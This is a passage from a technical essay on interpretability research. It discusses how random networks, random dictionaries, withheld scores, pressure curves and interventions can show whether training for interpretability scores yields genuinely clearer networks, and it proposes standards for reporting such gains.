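| Input-gradient penalties | Looked for, not found | Accuracy recovered when the patches were random |

Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neurons don't belong in the table because nothing about them was hidden. The sparsity constraint failed to give each neuron a single meaning.

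Hidden complexity mostly appeared where it improved performance. SoLU models without layer normalization performed like much smaller ones, and a bottleneck with a missing concept couldn't exceed an AUC of 0.875 without leaking information. By contrast, a network that stops using the grey patches can still read the digits, and the classifiers could lose much of their selectivity without becoming less accurate. This fits the view that a mild push towards interpretability is safest when an interpretable network can do the task equally well. The odd-or-even experiment is an exception, because the concept network gained nothing by leaking but still leaked, since its soft outputs contained more information than their labels implied.

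## How disguised complexity can be detected

Supporters and opponents of training on interpretability scores both need to distinguish a clearer network from one that has only learned to score well. The trained score rises in both cases, so they need other evidence. Researchers can compare the network with random networks, track a score that wasn't used in training, or count the parts of an explanation that the trained score leaves out. They can also change the network and its inputs and check whether the explanation still works.

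### Random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a test for learned features should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score each description, the language model used the description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

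In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained version. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier result that such scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

A further control suggests why random networks score so well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scores fell to near chance. In an ordinary random network, a word always enters as the same vector, and the random layers apparently preserve enough of it for a feature to pick that word out. One feature from an untrained network fires most strongly on the word "papers". A description saying so would be correct and could rightly score well, but a high score doesn't show that a dictionary has found something the network learned.

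To separate the two cases, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract features, but not in random ones. High entropy alone isn't a good sign, because the control's features also fired on many unrelated tokens. What distinguished the trained network was that some of its features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

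A random network is a poor check for gaming of an interpretability score, because it wasn't optimized to exploit the score. Suppose a random network scores 0.3 and a regularizer raises a trained network's score from 0.6 to 0.9. Comparing the two networks shows that the score responds to learning, but not whether the gain from 0.6 to 0.9 reflects a more interpretable network. Testing that also requires a network trained without the regularizer to the same task loss, and checks that don't rely on the score.

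### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. In the "frozen decoder" version, each feature's direction is random and fixed, but the encoder still learns when to activate the feature. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, apart from a learned activation threshold, and the directions are learned. In the "soft-frozen decoder" version, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

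The table gives their results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a text's sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing scores come from the RAVEL test.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
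| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches fully trained dictionaries on everything. They conclude that their baselines do match, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but the 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different baselines. Across two dictionary types and three layers from two models, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these two tests, even with only three runs of each.

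The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. If $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $f$ is a perpendicular direction that the model really uses, the dictionary can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

Here $d$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$, as required, and 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can greatly increase the overlap with $f$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature would almost never fall within reach of any starting direction, but that calculation is for $d$ pointing exactly along $f$. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the overlap with $f$ to 0.31, the causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

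Each test needs a baseline without the learning that the test is meant to detect. A description test depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so the fairest baseline is a dictionary with a frozen encoder. Only about 30% of that baseline's features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained dictionary averaged 0.90. The soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 is less surprising, because its encoder was still trained.

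The probing result is harder to dismiss. The frozen decoder's directions were random, yet it kept $(0.692 - 0.5)/(0.721 - 0.5) = 87\%$ of the trained dictionary's lead over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, repeating the runs where possible, and interpreting the gap on each score separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

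### Withheld scores

A withheld score is useful if its errors differ from those of the trained score. If training rewards units for firing on similar inputs, purity is a poor choice, because it also favours units that fire on very few inputs. A score that measures the effect of ablating the units would be better. Researchers also have to keep the withheld score out of every decision about the model, including the regularizer's weight and when to stop training.

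Researchers can compute an unusually good withheld score on synthetic data because they know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four types of dictionary with the correct size and L0. In the simplest version, where all features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200, where a match means a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, TopK found 43% and the other types found 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

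This shows that reconstruction can be good without the right features. However, TopK's advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where partly random versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one. A score that works well on synthetic data may therefore be a bad guide to real networks.

A withheld score that stays flat may also mean either that nothing improved or that the score is too insensitive to detect an improvement. In one of Heap and colleagues' tests, dictionaries only twice as wide as the layer, with four active features, had much worse reconstruction than the standard dictionaries but similar description scores. Before relying on a withheld score, researchers should check that it distinguishes cases they already know to be different, such as trained and random networks.

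### Pressure curves

A pressure curve plots the trained score and a withheld one at several regularizer weights, which can reveal where more pressure becomes harmful.

Heap and colleagues measured a curve of this kind for sparse autoencoders. Their synthetic data had 512 known features in 256 dimensions, and they varied the weight of the sparsity penalty from 0.001 to 100. Dictionaries with enough features recovered the true ones almost perfectly when the penalty weight was in a middle range, and did worse outside it.

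The true features of a real network are unknown, so researchers have to use other scores instead. The numbers in this table are invented and describe an image classifier fine-tuned with a regularizer that rewards MonoScore. Coverage is the share of a concept's images on which its unit fires. Ablation prediction is the correlation between the ablation effects people predict from the units' descriptions and the measured effects.

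| Regularizer weight | MonoScore (trained) | Task accuracy | Coverage (withheld) | Ablation prediction (withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 80.3% | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 80.4% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.03 | 0.55 | 80.1% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 79.6% | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 78.0% | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Up to a regularization weight of 0.03, MonoScore and ablation prediction rise together, so the units seem to be getting clearer. At 0.1, MonoScore rises by another 0.13, but ablation prediction falls and coverage drops by a third. MonoScore starts to fail as a proxy between these two weights. The fall in coverage suggests that units now score well by firing on fewer of the images they should detect. At 0.3, MonoScore is at its highest, but the descriptions predict ablations worse than they did before any regularization.

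Task accuracy is a weak warning sign because it falls by only 0.7 points between no regularizer and a weight of 0.1. Someone who watched only accuracy and MonoScore would probably choose a weight of 0.1 or more. A single correlation would also be misleading. The rank correlation between MonoScore and ablation prediction is 1 over the first three rows but −0.1 over all five, so the overall figure hides both the useful range and the harmful one.

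The exact turning point is uncertain. If ablation prediction varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, one run at each weight can't establish that the drop from 0.51 to 0.47 is real. With five runs at each weight, the drop would be just over twice its standard error of about 0.019. Estimating the gain at a weight of 0.03 would also require new data or another measure, because ablation prediction was used to help choose that weight.

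A pressure curve also applies only to the training setup it was measured on. Longer training adds pressure even at the same weight, and a larger network may learn to exploit the score at a weight that was safe for a smaller one.

### Counting the whole explanation

Researchers could measure some disguised complexity but usually don't. Reconstruction error is the simplest case. A dictionary may use fewer features only because it leaves more of the activations unexplained. Researchers can compare the two changes by expressing both as description length.

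If the errors are normally distributed and spread evenly over a layer's $n$ dimensions, raising their variance from $v_1$ to $v_2$ adds about

$$\frac{n}{2}\log_2\frac{v_2}{v_1}$$

bits to the cost of correcting them to a fixed precision. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a fall in explained variance from 0.85 to 0.79 adds $1152 \times \log_2(0.21/0.15) \approx 559$ bits per token. Naming one active feature from a dictionary of 73,728, with 7 bits for its strength, takes about 23 bits. The fall in explained variance therefore cancels the saving from removing about 24 active features. This treats all errors as equally important, so researchers should also report how much the reconstruction harms the model's predictions.

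Researchers should also measure activations before and after layer normalization, because SoLU's spread-out features looked negligible before it and could be strong after it.

L0 counts a barely active feature as one whole feature, while a measure weighted by activation strength almost ignores it. Zhang and Wang therefore report an effective sparsity that takes activation strength into account as well as L0. One simple version is $1/\sum_i \rho_i^2$, where $\rho_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. If one of 50 active features supplies half the activation and the other 49 share the rest equally, L0 is 50 but the effective number is about 4. The smaller number is a fair count only if ablating the other 49 together hardly changes what the model does.

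A network's complexity also depends on the connections between its features. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and predicted tokens, which gives about 331 million connections. Many of these are side effects of passing everything through a small residual stream. For example, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token, though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

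Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the rewritten model's predictions raised its loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. A computer can calculate most of these connections from a few small matrices, so the rewritten model isn't more complex in bits. But with so many connections, a short list of the features active on one prompt leaves out most of what a reader would need to understand the model on every prompt.

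Full accounting detects complexity only where researchers have thought to count it. It would not reveal that a circuit of the right size follows the wrong rule.

### Interventions and shifted inputs

A false explanation can match all the data used to build it, so researchers should also test whether an explanation predicts the results of changes they didn't use. Gao and colleagues tested this by putting an unmatched bracket in a code comment, and Drori did so by running circuits on same-gender prompts. The best changes are those for which a true explanation and a gamed one predict different results. For example, researchers could ablate a "polar bear" unit from the invented table and test the network on cartoons of polar bears as well as photographs.

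Readers should use the explanation to predict the effects of ablations before seeing the results, and the test should include ablations expected to have no effect. Without those cases, an explanation that links every unit to every behaviour would look successful. Researchers should also subtract what readers could have predicted without the explanation. Letting an adversary choose the ablations makes the test stricter, but an explanation that passes any finite set of tests could still fail on an untested change.

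A successful intervention supports some claims but not others. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions to interpretability, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
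| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this jailbroken prompt, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked on this run | It would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level of the causal hierarchy doesn't support a claim at a higher level. Under one classification, reconstruction and description scores are evidence of association, while ablating a circuit is an intervention. If a regularizer improves only a description score, the improvement is therefore not direct evidence that the network's units now play clearer causal roles.

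Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely impossible to verify without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about single prompts, since researchers can rerun a network on the same input with one activation changed. The harder problem is knowing what the changed activation represents. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, researchers can't tell from the data which one a direction represents.

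### When several explanations fit

Even good causal evidence may leave several explanations standing. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this in tiny networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, where many different circuits gave all the right answers. The problem is easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a network with four hidden neurons computes XOR for inputs of 0 and 1:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\underbrace{\big[\text{ReLU}(a-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-a)\big]}_{\text{circuit 1}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\underbrace{\big[\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)\big]}_{\text{circuit 2}}$$

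It answers yes if $y$ is above $\frac{1}{4}$. Each circuit has two neurons and still gives the right answers when researchers ablate the other circuit.

| Input | Whole network | Circuit 1 alone | Circuit 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs of 0 and 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| $a = 2$, $b = 0$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $a = \frac{1}{2}$, $b = \frac{1}{2}$ | Yes | No | Yes |

Size and accuracy give no reason to prefer one circuit over the other. Neither do shifted inputs, because each circuit matches the network on one new input and fails on the other. The necessity test helps because ablating either circuit alone leaves the network's answers correct, which suggests that the network uses both. In a large network, researchers usually can't check every combination this way.

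Dictionaries of different sizes can also yield different features. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data (summarized by Lin and Liu, 2026, in *Position*). Anyone who explains a network with one dictionary's features should therefore check whether another dictionary would support the same conclusion.

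This is a bigger problem for claims to have found *the* mechanism than for prediction. If 20 searches produce 20 different circuits that all predict the same failure on long lists, that prediction doesn't depend on which circuit is right. Running the search many times and reporting where the results agree is more informative than publishing the smallest circuit. It would also show whether a regularizer reduced the number of explanations that fit or only shortened one of them.

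### Reporting an interpretability gain

Lin and Liu argue that papers often treat a good score as if it established a cause. They propose that researchers who make a causal claim say so in the abstract and specify what kind of evidence is meant to establish it. They also ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the chosen parts cover every causal route and that the intervention doesn't activate routes the network doesn't normally use.

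None of the ten papers examined had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions. A second check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found one in the main text. The case for the proposal rests mainly on its logic. If a paper lists its assumptions, other researchers know what to test, although listing them doesn't make them true.

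For a claim that training made a network more interpretable, a useful report would contain:

- the property that improved and how the researchers define it, including which of the five criteria in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* they mean by "monosemantic"
- the same scores for an ordinary network with equal task loss, a random network and, if the explanation uses a dictionary, partly random dictionaries, each over several runs
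- a withheld score that the researchers chose before training, and the number of models and settings they tried
- results at every regularizer weight, including those where the withheld score got worse
- the full size of the explanation, with its reconstruction error, weak activations and any normalization
- predictions about interventions and shifted inputs, including the ones that failed
- the assumptions behind any causal claim, and how far repeated searches found the same explanation

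In the invented example, "regularization raised MonoScore from 0.30 to 0.80" would be true but misleading. It would be better to report that a regularization weight of 0.03 raised MonoScore to 0.55 and ablation prediction from 0.35 to 0.51 with almost no loss of accuracy, and that larger weights raised MonoScore further but, at the highest setting, produced units that missed most of their concept's images.
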